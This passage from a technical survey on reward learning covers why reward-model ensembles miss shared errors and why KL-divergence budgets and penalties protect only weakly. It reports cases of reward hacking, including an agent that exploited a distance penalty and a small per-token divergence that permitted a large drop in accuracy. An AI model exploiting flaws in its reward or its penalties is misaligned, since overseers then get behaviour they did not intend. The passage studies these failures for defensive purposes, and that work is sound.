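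Afrin and Shihab prove that an ensemble's scores can't reveal an error shared by all its members. Suppose every member overrates reckless behaviour by 2. The members would give the same scores if the true reward for reckless behaviour were 2 higher and they were all correct. No statistic computed from the scores, including disagreement, can distinguish the two cases.

Adding members helps less when their errors are correlated. If J members have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the average of their scores is as reliable as that of J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. With a correlation of 0.5, five members count as about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members counts as more than 2. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real judges counted as about 1.5.

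Ensemble members can share an error because they share a noise model. If they are fitted to the same data under the same wrong noise model, they approach the same wrong reward as the data grow, so their disagreement shrinks while the error remains. In the speed and safety example, every member would give speed five times the weight of safety. An ensemble is more useful if its members assume different noise models, such as lapse rates from zero to the highest the data allow. Comparing the members then repeats the refitting check at every step of optimisation, although it does not detect an error common to all the noise models.

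### Limits on distance from the demonstrations

Another common protection is to keep the policy close to a reference policy, such as a clone of the demonstrator, where more data supports the inferred reward. The optimiser can either cap the distance between the two policies or subtract a penalty for it from the reward. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Aouad and colleagues calculate how much a policy can gain within such a budget. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards. A policy within a divergence of K of the reference policy can then improve on it by at most σ√(2K). The same proof applied to the negative of the reward shows that the policy can't lose more than this either. When K is 0.5, the policy can gain or lose at most one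 standard deviation. A budget tight enough to prevent a large loss therefore also prevents a large gain, which is a serious drawback when the aim is reward extrapolation.

Their results suggest raising the budget in proportion to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. That rule relies on the reward becoming more accurate with more comparisons, which may not happen if the noise model is wrong.

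Penalties have had mixed results. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty had the same effect on the true return as stopping early. It did not improve the return available at a given distance, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings. Tien and colleagues penalised behaviour that differed from the training data, using a network to estimate the difference. Performance got even worse because the agent exploited the penalty as well.

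Small changes can also do harm if they are well aimed. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy had fallen to 33% when the reported divergence was only 0.007. This divergence was probably averaged over tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time, because a divergence of 0.007 over whole answers would allow accuracy to fall from 50% only to about 44%. A limit that looks strict for each token can permit a large change over a long answer, so practitioners should calculate the divergence over complete trajectories.
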